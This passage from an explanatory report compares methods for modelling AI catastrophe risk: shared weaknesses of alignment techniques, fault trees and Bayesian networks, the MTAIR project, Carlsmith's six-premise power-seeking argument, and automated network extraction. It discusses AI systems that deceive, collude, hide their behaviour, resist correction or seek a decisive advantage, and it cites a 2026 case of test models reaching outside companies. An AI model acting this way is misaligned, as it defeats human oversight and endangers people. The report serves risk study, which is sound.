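| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
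| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to that condition. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong, share five weaknesses, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong have identical rows. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that clearly threatens both. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

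Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. Their discussion also disagrees with their table in places. In the discussion, they write that AIs trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that extreme ability is a failure mode for Scientist AI. If the discussion is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two. That is twice as many as representation engineering has, which undercuts the claim that iterated amplification is among the techniques with the fewest.

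Counting shared weaknesses doesn't measure how correlated two techniques' failures are, because two techniques that share one likely condition may fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones. The table gives no probabilities. The comparison also excludes monitoring and governance controls, which Dung and Mai think are promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques compared.

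The safety tax column shows another way racing can connect failures. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are vulnerable to this tax because they would probably require a developer to give up a lot of performance or use a lot of human labour. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid such burdens for fear of falling behind. A race could therefore raise the risk without changing any technique's reliability, by pushing developers towards the low-tax techniques that tend to fail under the same conditions. A model that only raises each barrier's failure probability under racing would leave this out, because racing also changes which barriers exist. Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects, which would not face the same competitive pressure.

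### A contractor shared by two developers

Failures at separate companies can also have a common cause. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests run by the same contractor. An analyst who drew a separate fault tree for each developer would put "the test environment fails to contain the model" in both trees, but neither tree would show that the two events might have the same source.

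Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contractor's set-up has a fault with probability 0.04. With the fault, each developer's model escapes with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Without it, neither model escapes. Each developer's tree would correctly give a probability of 0.02 that its own model escapes. Multiplying the two results would give 0.0004 for both models escaping, but the true probability is 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01, which is 25 times as high. If one developer learns that the other's model escaped, and knows that they use the same contractor, it should raise its estimate for its own model from 0.02 to 0.5.

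Two incidents do not establish that the contractor was the cause. A firm that runs many tests will be involved in many incidents, and the two models may have had similar tendencies that no contractor could have contained. Both developers might also have asked for the same unsafe set-up. It would help to know whether one fault in the set-up explains both cases, and whether the same models stayed contained when other firms tested them.

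Bao and colleagues distinguish the cause of a failure from the "coupling factor" that lets it reach several components. A contractor could be the coupling factor while the cause is further upstream, such as developers all wanting their results before a launch. Replacing the contractor would then break this link, but the next firm would face the same pressure.

Nuclear regulators face a version of this problem at sites with several reactors. NRC staff and the Idaho National Laboratory have discussed the need for revised guidance on common causes of failure that affect more than one reactor, partly because uncertain modelling can overestimate these causes or miss them. For AI, an analyst could draw one tree for all developers and show the contractor's fault as the same single event under each developer's branch. The analyst would need to know which developers use which contractors and what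 the contractors reuse across clients.

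## Bayesian networks and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

To add a condition such as racing to a fault tree, an analyst can first convert the tree into a Bayesian network. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) shows that every fault tree has an equivalent network and gives rules for building it. Converting the cyberattack tree takes three steps.

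1. Each bottom event becomes a node without parents and keeps its probability: 0.1 for the dangerous ability, 0.2 for running out of time, 0.1 for a flawed test and 0.05 for the filter's failure. An event that appears in several places in a tree, like the shared contractor's fault, becomes a single node.
2. Each gate becomes a node, together with the event it produces, and the gate's inputs become its parents.
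3. The gate's logic becomes a conditional probability table that contains only zeros and ones.

The OR gate under "testing misses the ability" gives this table:

| Testers run out of time | Test is flawed | Probability that testing misses the ability |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

The AND gate under the attack has three inputs, so its table has eight rows. The table has a 1 only in the row where the system has the ability, testing misses it and the filter fails. The probability of an attack in the network is 0.0014, the same as in the tree.

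### Adding racing above the bottom events

Competitive pressure could not go under the tree's OR gate, but adding it to the network takes only an arrow to "testers run out of time" and two probabilities in place of the 0.2, one third under pressure and zero without it. Suppose pressure also affects the filter, which fails with probability 0.07 under pressure and 0.02 without it. If the probability of pressure is 0.6, the filter's overall failure rate is still 0.05.

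The probability of any complete story is then

P(pressure) × P(ability) × P(flawed test) × P(out of time | pressure) × P(filter fails | pressure) × P(missed | out of time, flawed test) × P(attack | ability, missed, filter fails).

The last two factors come from the gates, so they are always 0 or 1. Adding up the stories that end in an attack gives

0.1 × (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.00176.

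That is about a quarter more than 0.0014, because pressure is now a common cause of both failures. The gates' tables have not changed.

### Reasoning backwards and softening the gates

Portinale and Bobbio tried the method on an industrial controller with three parallel channels, a device that takes a majority vote among them, and two power supplies. The probability that the controller has failed by 400,000 hours is 0.22. At that point, a channel's input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than its output unit (0.106 versus 0.093). But if the whole controller is known to have failed, the output unit is more likely to be faulty (0.204 versus 0.172), because the input side has more redundancy. Standard fault tree analysis does not give these updated probabilities directly.

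An analyst can also replace the zeros and ones with probabilities in between. If the controller can use a spare power supply 30 per cent of the time, then losing both its own supplies causes it to fail with probability 0.7 instead of 1. A small "leak" probability can cover causes the analyst has left out, like a catch-all node in a fault tree.

Minimal cut sets no longer make sense when softer gates mean that no set of failures is certain to cause the top event. Portinale and Bobbio suggest instead ranking complete explanations, which state whether each component worked or failed. In their example, the 18th most likely explanation is that all three processors failed and everything else worked. A list of minimal cut sets would omit it, since two failed processors are already enough to cause the top event.

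### Large tables and the noisy-OR rule

The table for a variable with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows, or 59,049 if each parent has three possible values. Most rows describe combinations of circumstances that no expert has ever seen.

The noisy-OR rule replaces the table with one number for each cause, the probability that this cause would produce the effect by itself. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

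P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities for the causes that are present, and p₀ is a background probability for everything the model leaves out. A model with ten possible causes therefore needs eleven probabilities.

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) tested the rule on a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. A plant pathologist supplied the probabilities. Late growth, which makes a tree vulnerable to cold, had probability 0.1 with no known cause, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone and 0.8 after late pruning alone. The last two figures both include the background probability, so the calculation divides by 0.9 to avoid counting it twice. With both causes present, the probability of no late growth is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.089, so the probability of late growth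 is 0.91. The pathologist's direct estimate was 0.9. For a symptom with more complicated causes, the rule needed five numbers instead of 18, and its results differed from the pathologist's own figures by at most 0.15.

The saving depends on the causes acting separately. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) states this condition as a requirement that one cause's effect not depend on which other causes have already acted. Competitive pressure often violates it. Suppose a flaw in the filter lets an attack through with probability 0.2 if the staff have time to look for flaws, and 0.6 if they are in a hurry. Hurry does no harm if the filter has no flaw, so the noisy-OR rule would give it a zero probability of causing an attack. For a flawed filter and a hurried staff, the rule would then calculate 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 instead of 0.6.

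*Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (2013) draws the same distinction with a medical example. Each parent in a noisy-OR gate has to be a cause, not a factor like a patient's age that only modulates the effect of the other parents. Racing is usually a modulating factor too. An analyst can still use the rule for direct failures and put racing one level higher, where it changes how often each failure happens. For example, the analyst can add a node for "the staff fail to repair the flaw", with hurry as its parent.

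Henrion's project also shows how an analyst might notice that an upstream condition is missing. The first version of the network had arrows from records of cold winters to cold damage in the orchard and to reports of cold damage in the region. The pathologist then judged that the damage and the reports were still related even when the weather records were known. The missing node was the actual cold damage in the region, which nobody observed directly. Similarly, if failed tests and failed filters still tend to coincide after an analyst has accounted for every known deadline, the network is probably missing a common cause.

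Errors in the probability of an upstream condition shrink as they pass down a single chain. In the cyberattack network with only the arrow from pressure to testing, if the system has the dangerous ability, pressure raises the probability of failed testing by 0.3, and failed testing raises the probability of an attack by 0.05. Henrion's rule is to multiply these two effects, so overestimating the probability of pressure by 0.2 overestimates the probability of an attack by only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003. But the probability of an attack with such a system is only 0.014, so the error is about a fifth of the total.

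### From a map of disagreements to a model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) used a network to represent the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk. It began with a diagram in *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* by Cottier and Shah (2019), who wanted researchers to see which assumptions they disagreed about. The diagram's boxes contain questions, such as whether the first AI to match people at almost all economically relevant mental work will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Arrows for "yes", "no" and "defer" lead to other hypotheses, possible disasters and approaches to safety research. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows represent soft relations between ideas, not strict logical implications.

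The box labeled "Creeping failure?" describes something similar to enfeeblement. It represents whether AI could gain influence so gradually that small problems accumulate into a catastrophe. At each step, the economic benefits of relying on AI a little more could outweigh the problems, until people depend on a system that may collapse or drift away from their values.

Most of the map concerns technical questions. A commenter on the post pointed out that the map omitted deliberate misuse, the ways AI might worsen other dangers such as nuclear war, and the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default. One of the mapmakers agreed that this last question "seems like a real crux".

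The MTAIR team set out to enlarge the map and turn it into software. The series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, which the team began publishing in 2021, presents a preliminary version in eight posts. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing and calculating decision models. In the model, which has no loops, each oval is a hypothesis or a quantity, small squares represent AND, OR and NOT, and a "module" is a box that contains a smaller network.

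An arrow in MTAIR means that information about the first node changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the fourth post, for example, an arrow runs from the date when advanced AI arrives to the number of scientific breakthroughs still needed to build it. If advanced AI is close, few breakthroughs can remain. But a law that delayed advanced AI by ten years would not increase the number of breakthroughs required. A reader who wants to know what a policy would change therefore has to decide whether each arrow represents a cause.

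### From routes to advanced AI to misalignment

The model centres on "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. The first modules estimate when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be. They compare seven routes, including current deep learning, simulated evolution, software copies of human brains and a catch-all for other methods. Each route generally needs enough computing power and suitable software, and the earliest route to succeed sets the date. The team points out that taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to make the estimate too early, while taking the latest date among several requirements tends to make it too late. They don't know which bias is larger.

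In the model, a race between companies to build HLMI raises a project's budget towards the share of the world economy that technology firms spend on research. A large government project, which the team thinks especially likely if major governments race, would raise the budget to about 1 per cent of the richest country's output. A race also speeds up progress in algorithms. These effects make HLMI arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research.

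The next modules describe the "takeoff" from HLMI to much more capable systems. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the views of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic as different settings of the same four nodes:

| View | AI improves itself explosively | Sudden jump in ability around HLMI | Growth of the world economy afterwards | Many comparably powerful systems |
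|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | yes | yes | accelerates almost at once | no |
| Christiano | yes | no | accelerates, with doublings of about a year on the way | yes |
| Hanson | no | no | doubles every few weeks or months | yes |
| Sceptic | no | no | doubles over years or longer | yes |

The last column strongly influences which catastrophe is possible later in the model. A sudden jump or high fixed costs that keep competitors out would probably leave one project ahead of everyone else. If AI systems can easily trade improvements with one another, a leader's advantage spreads to other projects.

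Further modules cover safety research and the danger that training produces an AI with goals of its own. They feed into "Misaligned HLMI", which requires three conditions:

- somebody builds HLMI
- people cannot correct its behaviour as they go
- nobody has found a way to align it in advance

The second condition depends on whether the AI accepts correction and whether it hides its behaviour. It also depends on how fast AI is improving, because rapid progress leaves less time to notice and fix a problem. A race that only made HLMI arrive sooner would therefore mostly reduce the chance of aligning it in advance, while a fast takeoff would mostly reduce the chance of correcting it afterwards.

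### The path to a decisive strategic advantage

The first catastrophic outcome, "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", resembles the top event of ASI-PATH. In this outcome, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its interests conflict with humanity's. A project includes the AI and the people who can direct it, and may be a company team, a government laboratory, an army or a coalition.

A project can gain the advantage in three ways. The first HLMI may pull ahead before rivals exist, one HLMI among several may overtake the rest, or several may form a coalition. In every case, "governing systems" must fail to stop it. These include governments, institutions, laws, norms and other AI systems. Governance is therefore a barrier on this path, and its failure counts as a direct failure.

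Lead time, a project's head start over its rivals, is an upstream condition. One module compares it with how long the project would take to produce more than half of the world's economic output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project starts with 0.1 per cent of world output and doubles its production every month while the rest of the economy stands still. It needs ten doublings, which take ten months, so a one-year lead is enough but a six-month lead is not. If each doubling took a year, the project would need a ten-year lead. The team considers this a demanding test because it assumes that the project never seizes resources, manipulates anyone or attacks its opponents. Political leaders have taken over countries while controlling much less than half of the national economy.

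For this path to lead to catastrophe, a project that could gain the advantage must also try to gain it. The model allows for an AI that seeks influence on its own and for an obedient AI whose operators tell it to take over. Finally, the project must be misaligned, through either its AI or the people in charge. This path therefore includes a catastrophe in which the technology works as its operators intend.

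A close race has mixed effects on this outcome. It brings HLMI forward, which makes misalignment more likely, but it also shortens lead times, which makes it harder for one project to dominate. The model's other outcomes become possible only when no project dominates, so an analyst who looked at this outcome alone might think close competition is more protective than it is.

### Gradual loss of control

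MTAIR's "Loss of Control" module covers disasters in which many HLMI systems exist and no project or coalition gains a decisive advantage. It has three outcomes.

| Requirement | Slow-rolling Catastrophe | Correlated Automation Failure | Extreme Moloch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project gains a decisive advantage | yes | yes | yes |
| HLMI is misaligned | yes | yes | no |
| Society depends on AI | yes | yes | no |
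| Further requirement | AIs pursue targets that differ badly from what people want | AIs seek influence | extreme competition destroys most of what people value |

The path to the first two starts with several comparably powerful systems, which makes it less likely that one project will dominate. The systems are misaligned, but people can still switch them off at first. Two upstream conditions then make society more dependent on them. One is the incentive to remove humans from the loop, since a firm whose managers review every decision is slower than a rival that lets its AI act alone. The other is rapid economic growth after HLMI. Once people depend on the systems, they may be unable to "pull the plug" or recover from a collapse.

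The path then splits into two scenarios. In a Slow-rolling Catastrophe, the systems pursue measurable stand-ins for human goals, such as sales or reported satisfaction, until civilisation has gone irreversibly off course. In a Correlated Automation Failure, the systems seek influence and together take power from people. They may or may not keep competing with one another afterwards.

The incentive to remove humans passes the screening-off test. As the team describes the model, if an analyst already knows how much society depends on AI, learning how strong the incentive was does not change the probability of either outcome. This makes calculation easier but may be too simple. The same incentive could lead firms to replace the people who would have noticed that the targets were wrong. In that case, the model also needs an arrow from the incentive to the failure to correct course.

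### Extreme Moloch

Extreme Moloch takes its name from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch represents competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they care about. In MTAIR's version, HLMI helps individuals and groups get more of what they want, but their competition destroys most of the potential value. For example, two rival states might each spend nearly everything on weapons because whichever spent less would lose, even though each state's AI obeys it perfectly and neither AI has malfunctioned.

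Extreme Moloch also does not require society to depend on AI, because people could choose to compete this way even if they could switch every system off. Setting "Misaligned HLMI" to "no" therefore eliminates the module's other two outcomes but does not affect Extreme Moloch. This makes competition a direct cause here, as in the earlier cases of racing without a technical failure. The team also allows for human irrationality as a cause.

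Naming "competition destroys most of what people value" as a requirement arguably explains little, because the phrase already describes the catastrophe. The model includes several layers of causes for misalignment, such as failed research and training that produces deceptive goals. For Extreme Moloch, the team describes little beyond a world with several powerful actors and the severity of their competition. An analyst who wanted to prevent it would need to know when competitors can make agreements, whether they can verify them and who could enforce them.

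### Where the social side is thin

MTAIR's level of detail is also uneven beyond this outcome. It has nodes for the average number of animals alive over evolutionary history and for the computation performed by a single neuron, which it uses to estimate the computing power required to simulate evolution. It includes a general condition that governing systems must fail, but does not describe in comparable detail which laws or institutions might fail, or why. The top-level diagram has a module for the race to HLMI, but none of the eight posts is about it.

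Much of this comes from the project's origin. Cottier and Shah had mapped disagreements among researchers who worked mainly on technical safety, and those disagreements were already spelled out in enough detail to diagram. The mapmaker who answered the commenter thought too little had been written on misuse and structural risks to make a similar map, and that somebody might first need to set out the best arguments.

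MTAIR still represents more social factors than ASI-PATH does. Its network already includes racing, lead time and the incentive to remove humans, so a critic can propose adding an arrow instead of building a new model. One obvious addition is an arrow from racing to careless testing, separate from the effect of racing on when HLMI arrives.

### Binary logic and no way back

The team lists several faults in the failure-mode part of the model. They think the logic is too binary, and that outcomes should be less discrete and the steps from cause to effect less absolute. For example, the model assumes that a misaligned project with a decisive advantage will certainly cause an existential catastrophe if it has an interest in doing so. In a Bayesian network, that assumption is a probability of 1 in a table. Modelers could easily replace it with 0.9, just as Portinale and Bobbio softened the gate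 for the spare power supply, but justifying that number would be harder.

Fixing other faults would require new nodes. The model leaves out cases in which people temporarily lose control of AI systems and then regain it. It also leaves out worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not, although aligned systems might help to restrain the rest. The model does not describe the catastrophes in detail, because they could take so many forms. MTAIR's outcomes are points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely.

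### What the project quantified

MTAIR assigned rough values to some of its inputs. For example, the "few breakthroughs" setting means at most two new paradigms in AI research and at most nine smaller advances, while the intermediate setting means three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 smaller advances. The modules for computing power calculate explicitly from budgets, prices and estimates of the computation required. The team still planned to add a probability distribution for economic growth after HLMI.

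The posts give no probabilities for the catastrophic outcomes. When the series began, the team described the quantitative half of the project as largely in the planning phase. The team intended to obtain probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and run many random simulations to calculate the outcomes. The abstract of the 2022 summary report describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates" but reports no estimates.

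The team did not ask experts for probabilities straight away because researchers disagreed about what some of the terms meant, so two people who gave different probabilities for the same node might have been answering different questions. The team instead designed a card-sorting exercise, adapted from anthropology and sociology. An expert arranges cards bearing AI safety terms into groups, adds any that are missing and explains the choices aloud. An interviewer asks how the expert understands each term and whether colleagues would agree. When the team described the exercise, they had tried it among themselves but not yet with outside experts.

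## Upstream conditions inside chains of conditional probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises and assigns a probability to each. The MTAIR team's large map of the debate, by contrast, puts no probability on its catastrophes. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and several later models start from it.

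The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that give power to whoever does them well, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". All six premises refer to the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it |
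|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 |
| 3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
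| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 |

The probability that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. This multiplication doesn't assume independence, unlike the products of barrier failures in the 2026 bow-tie, because each number already takes the earlier premises as given. If strong incentives to deploy APS systems also make developers careless, the 0.65 for premise 4 should include that.

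In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. Raising any one of premises 1, 2, 4 and 6 to certainty would not bring the total to 10 per cent, and premise 3 or 5 would have to rise from 0.40 to about 0.78. The total also reaches 10 per cent if each of the first five numbers rises by only a seventh, so that 0.65 becomes 0.74 and 0.40 becomes 0.46. Someone who changed their mind about one condition that affects the whole chain could easily make five adjustments of that size.

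### Competition has no number of its own

Premise 2 is about incentives, but a single developer with no rivals could have a strong incentive to deploy a useful system. The incentive to deploy it before anyone knows whether it is safe belongs under premise 4. Carlsmith discusses "externalities and competition" and the number of relevant actors as risk factors there, in his chapter on deployment. Racing might also leave developers less time to find easier ways of building safe systems (premise 3), or make rivals slow to cooperate against a system already causing damage (premise 5). It could influence four of the six probabilities, and a reader cannot isolate its effect on any of them.

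Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intense race has a probability of 0.5 if the first three premises are true, and that it affects only premises 4 and 5.

| | Intense race | No intense race |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of premise 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of premise 5, given premise 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Premise 4 then has an overall probability of 0.65, as in Carlsmith's chain. If premise 4 is true, the probability of a race rises to 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.62, and the probability of premise 5 is 0.62 × 0.50 + 0.38 × 0.24 ≈ 0.40, which also matches Carlsmith's number.

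If a reader now assigns an intense race a probability of 0.9, premise 4 should rise to 0.77 and premise 5 to 0.48, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent. A reader who thinks of racing as a deployment problem, and so changes only premise 4 and leaves premise 5 at 0.40, gets 6.1 per cent and misses more than half of the increase. The mistake can't be detected from the chain itself, because 0.77 followed by 0.40 is a possible pair of probabilities.

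The six numbers also do not determine how much racing matters. In this example the risk is 7.9 per cent with an intense race and 2.4 per cent without one, but the same 0.65 and 0.40 would fit a world in which racing made no difference. Two people could agree on every number in Carlsmith's chain and still disagree about whether ending the race would cut the risk by more than half or leave it unchanged.

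### An adjustable version of the chain

Martin, Chrisman and Englander rebuilt Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities in Analytica as part of the MTAIR project (*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, 2023). Users open the model in a browser and set the probabilities with sliders. The model contains roughly 150 objects in three groups: Carlsmith's argument, a set of "outside view" arguments, and the logic that combines the two.

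Open Philanthropy asked other AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and supply their own numbers, which users can load. The reviewers' median is 9.15 per cent, but their results vary enormously. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's decomposition.

Martin and colleagues represented the spread of opinion by fitting a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise, then multiplying random draws from the six curves. Half of the resulting simulated experts put the probability of catastrophe below 1 per cent, and about a tenth put it above 15 per cent. The simulated panel's median is thus far below that of the real panel.

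The independent draws probably explain much of this gap. A simulated expert can combine one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about everything else, and one very low number is enough to make the product tiny. If a single outlook raised or lowered all six answers together, the median of the product would equal the product of the six medians.

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are probably correlated and that the model leaves this out. For two uncertain numbers x and y, the average of the product is

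E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if people who give a high x also tend to give a high y. Opinions about racing could easily produce such a pattern. The average product would then be higher than independence implies, just as a shared race makes several barriers more likely to fail together.

An outside view judges a claim by the record of similar claims instead of working through its steps. The model uses five comparisons:

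- cases in which a new species displaced an old one
- past arguments that humanity faced extinction
- claims that one particular century is the most important in history
- long-range predictions by futurists
- predictions that a technology would transform society

Users rate how strongly these comparisons support the risk and decide how much weight to give them relative to the chain. In a workshop on the model, research fellows recommended equal weights.

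The discussion of extinction arguments introduces an upstream condition, "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a predicted disaster. Martin and colleagues point out that even the Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war. The possibility that governments and companies would slow down once they were frightened fits most naturally in premises 4 and 5. In the model, it instead affects an outside-view rating, which is averaged with the chain's result. A user who has already allowed for a strong response in the premises may count it twice.

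Workshop participants also objected to the chain itself. The $1 trillion milestone fits badly with a quiet takeover through manipulation, or with people handing power to a system that only seems aligned. Premise 3 can be true in a world where careful developers lead with aligned systems and reckless competitors follow with misaligned ones. Anyone estimating premise 4 must therefore average over worlds where aligned systems already help with defence, worlds where early accidents have provoked a crackdown, and worlds where nobody had any warning. The intensity of the race would affect how much weight each kind of world gets. Participants also complained that the model leaves out structural catastrophes, which need no power-seeking system.

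A commenter on the article predicted that an economist would instead want a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and hackers, and of how each responds to the others. Another participant replied that analysts have no mathematical model of the chance of a war over Taiwan either, and rely on war games and expert judgment. That is a reasonable defence of using judgment to estimate the probabilities, but it doesn't justify leaving racing out, since experts could estimate the probability of an intense race as easily as that of premise 4.

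### A network with a node for incentives

*AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by TD_Pilditch, replaces the chain with a Bayesian network of 11 nodes. Pilditch, who claims expertise in modelling complex inference but none in AI, objects that a chain gives each event a single line of causes, although real events often have several causes and share causes with other events.

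The network is organized around motive, opportunity and means, as in a murder trial. To cause a catastrophe, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs misaligned goals (motive), a way around human control (opportunity) and enough power (means). The AGI must also exist, and the network has a separate node for people's incentive to build and deploy it. The following calculation uses Pilditch's central values for 2070.

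1. A viable design exists (0.65), building it is affordable (0.65), and the system in which people install the AGI, such as a military or commercial network, gives it enough power to cause a catastrophe (0.20). All three hold with probability 0.0845.
2. The people installing the AGI may understand that surrounding system poorly (0.40). If so, misaligned goals and escape from control have probability 0.8 each, and otherwise 0.6 each. Both occur with probability 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.472.
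3. The AGI's dangerous features are hidden with probability 0.5. An incentive to build and deploy it exists with probability 0.8 if they are hidden but only 0.01 if people can see them, which averages 0.405.
4. With an incentive, somebody builds the AGI with probability 0.95, and it then causes the catastrophe with probability 0.95. Without one, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The average over both cases is 0.405 × 0.9025 + 0.595 × 0.05 ≈ 0.395.

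The product of the probabilities in the chain is about 1.6 per cent. Pilditch's simulation, which varies the inputs 10,000 times for each year, gives 1.68 per cent by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and 6.53 per cent by 2100. If somebody has built an AGI by 2070, the probability of catastrophe by that year is 5.32 per cent.

This model has a node for incentive but still none for competition. The incentive node represents whether humanity wants to build and deploy the AGI. It depends on whether the AGI is misaligned, can escape control and has enough power, and on whether people can see these features. In a race, however, each developer may deploy something that humanity as a whole would rather not have. Competition mainly enters through the 0.5 chance that somebody builds an AGI even without an incentive. Pilditch justifies this number by weighing prisoner's dilemmas, rival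 interests and curiosity against the difficulty of sustaining investment in a project nobody wants.

A reader who expects an intense race might raise that 0.5 to 0.95, but this would only increase the result from 1.6 to 1.7 per cent. The same reader should probably also raise the 0.1 chance that an unwanted AGI causes a catastrophe and the 0.01 chance that developers want a system they know to be dangerous. Raising these to 0.6 and 0.5 as well gives 3.1 per cent. As with Carlsmith's chain, the reader has to change several numbers to express one opinion about racing, and here the numbers are in three different tables.

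Pilditch introduces the incentive node with a simpler example. Building an AGI is feasible with probability 0.3, and if it is feasible, somebody succeeds with probability 0.8, so the probability that an AGI is built is 24 per cent. Pilditch then adds an incentive, which is present with probability 0.6. If an AGI is feasible, the probability of success is 0.9 with the incentive and 0.05 without it, which lowers the overall probability to about 17 per cent. Pilditch calls the first answer a systematic overestimate caused by leaving out incentives.

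But the difference comes from the new numbers. They imply that a feasible AGI gets built with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, which contradicts the original 0.8. Thinking about incentives may well show that 0.8 was too high, but it could equally show that it was too low. If 0.8 was right, the weighted average in the larger model has to be 0.8 too.

### Extracting networks from text

Building such networks by hand takes a long time. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis, tries to do it with language models. The system, AMTAIR, works in five stages:

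1. A program converts the document to plain text and picks out the parts that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the claims and records which ones influence which. The program then writes a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model answers from the text, turning words such as "likely" into numbers.
3. The program converts the answers into a table and checks it for loops and for missing or inconsistent probabilities.
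4. It builds the Bayesian network.
5. It displays the network so that users can click on nodes and rearrange them.

Meyer separates structure from probabilities so that a person can correct the arrows before the language model supplies any numbers. AMTAIR produced a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report. In this network, incentives to build APS systems influence the decision to deploy them despite misalignment, which the six-step chain does not show separately.

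Few texts state every probability that a network requires. AMTAIR uses a maximum-entropy rule to fill each gap with the least informative value, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no variable about which nothing else is known. This could be a problem for upstream conditions, which authors often describe without numbers. If a paper says only that racing encourages deployment, and the program enters 0.5 for deployment both with and without racing, the network includes an arrow from racing to deployment, but the arrow has no effect on the result.

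The thesis's simplest test is a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The output lists a probability of 0.448 that the sprinkler is on and 0.322 that the grass is wet. But the conditional probabilities in the same output imply 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.45 for the grass, so the two figures seem to be swapped. A similar error would be much harder to notice in a network of 23 nodes than in this one, which has three and can be checked by hand.

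In a harder test, two people experienced in formal logic each built a network by hand from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. The four main mechanisms they found are all broad social conditions: arms races between states, concentrated corporate power, stable repressive regimes and compromised political decision-making. They agreed almost perfectly about the main causes and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. One reason is vague wording. Meyer suggests that reasonable readers could assign the claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

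Each person needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. This comparison shows how much careful readers disagree with one another, not the software's error rate. Meyer argues that extraction would be worthwhile even at 80 per cent of human accuracy, but the 80 per cent is an assumption. The thesis's abstract describes the validation as "preliminary". The "Red-Teaming Results" section of the later *Discussion* chapter describes attacks that somebody should try on the system, such as contradictory or circular arguments.

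The same chapter illustrates a likely error with a sentence claiming that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives favour capabilities over safety, so technical solutions alone look insufficient. The software might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. The network would then contain both nodes but lack the arrow from an upstream condition to a direct failure.

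Meyer represents policies as changes to a network's probabilities. In an illustrative case, developers deploy a misaligned system with probability 0.7 because competitive pressure outweighs their concern for safety. Meyer then adds a law requiring safety certification before deployment. Guessing from other kinds of regulation that the law would be 80 to 90 per cent effective, Meyer lowers the probability of deployment to between 0.1 and 0.2. The risk of existential catastrophe falls from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

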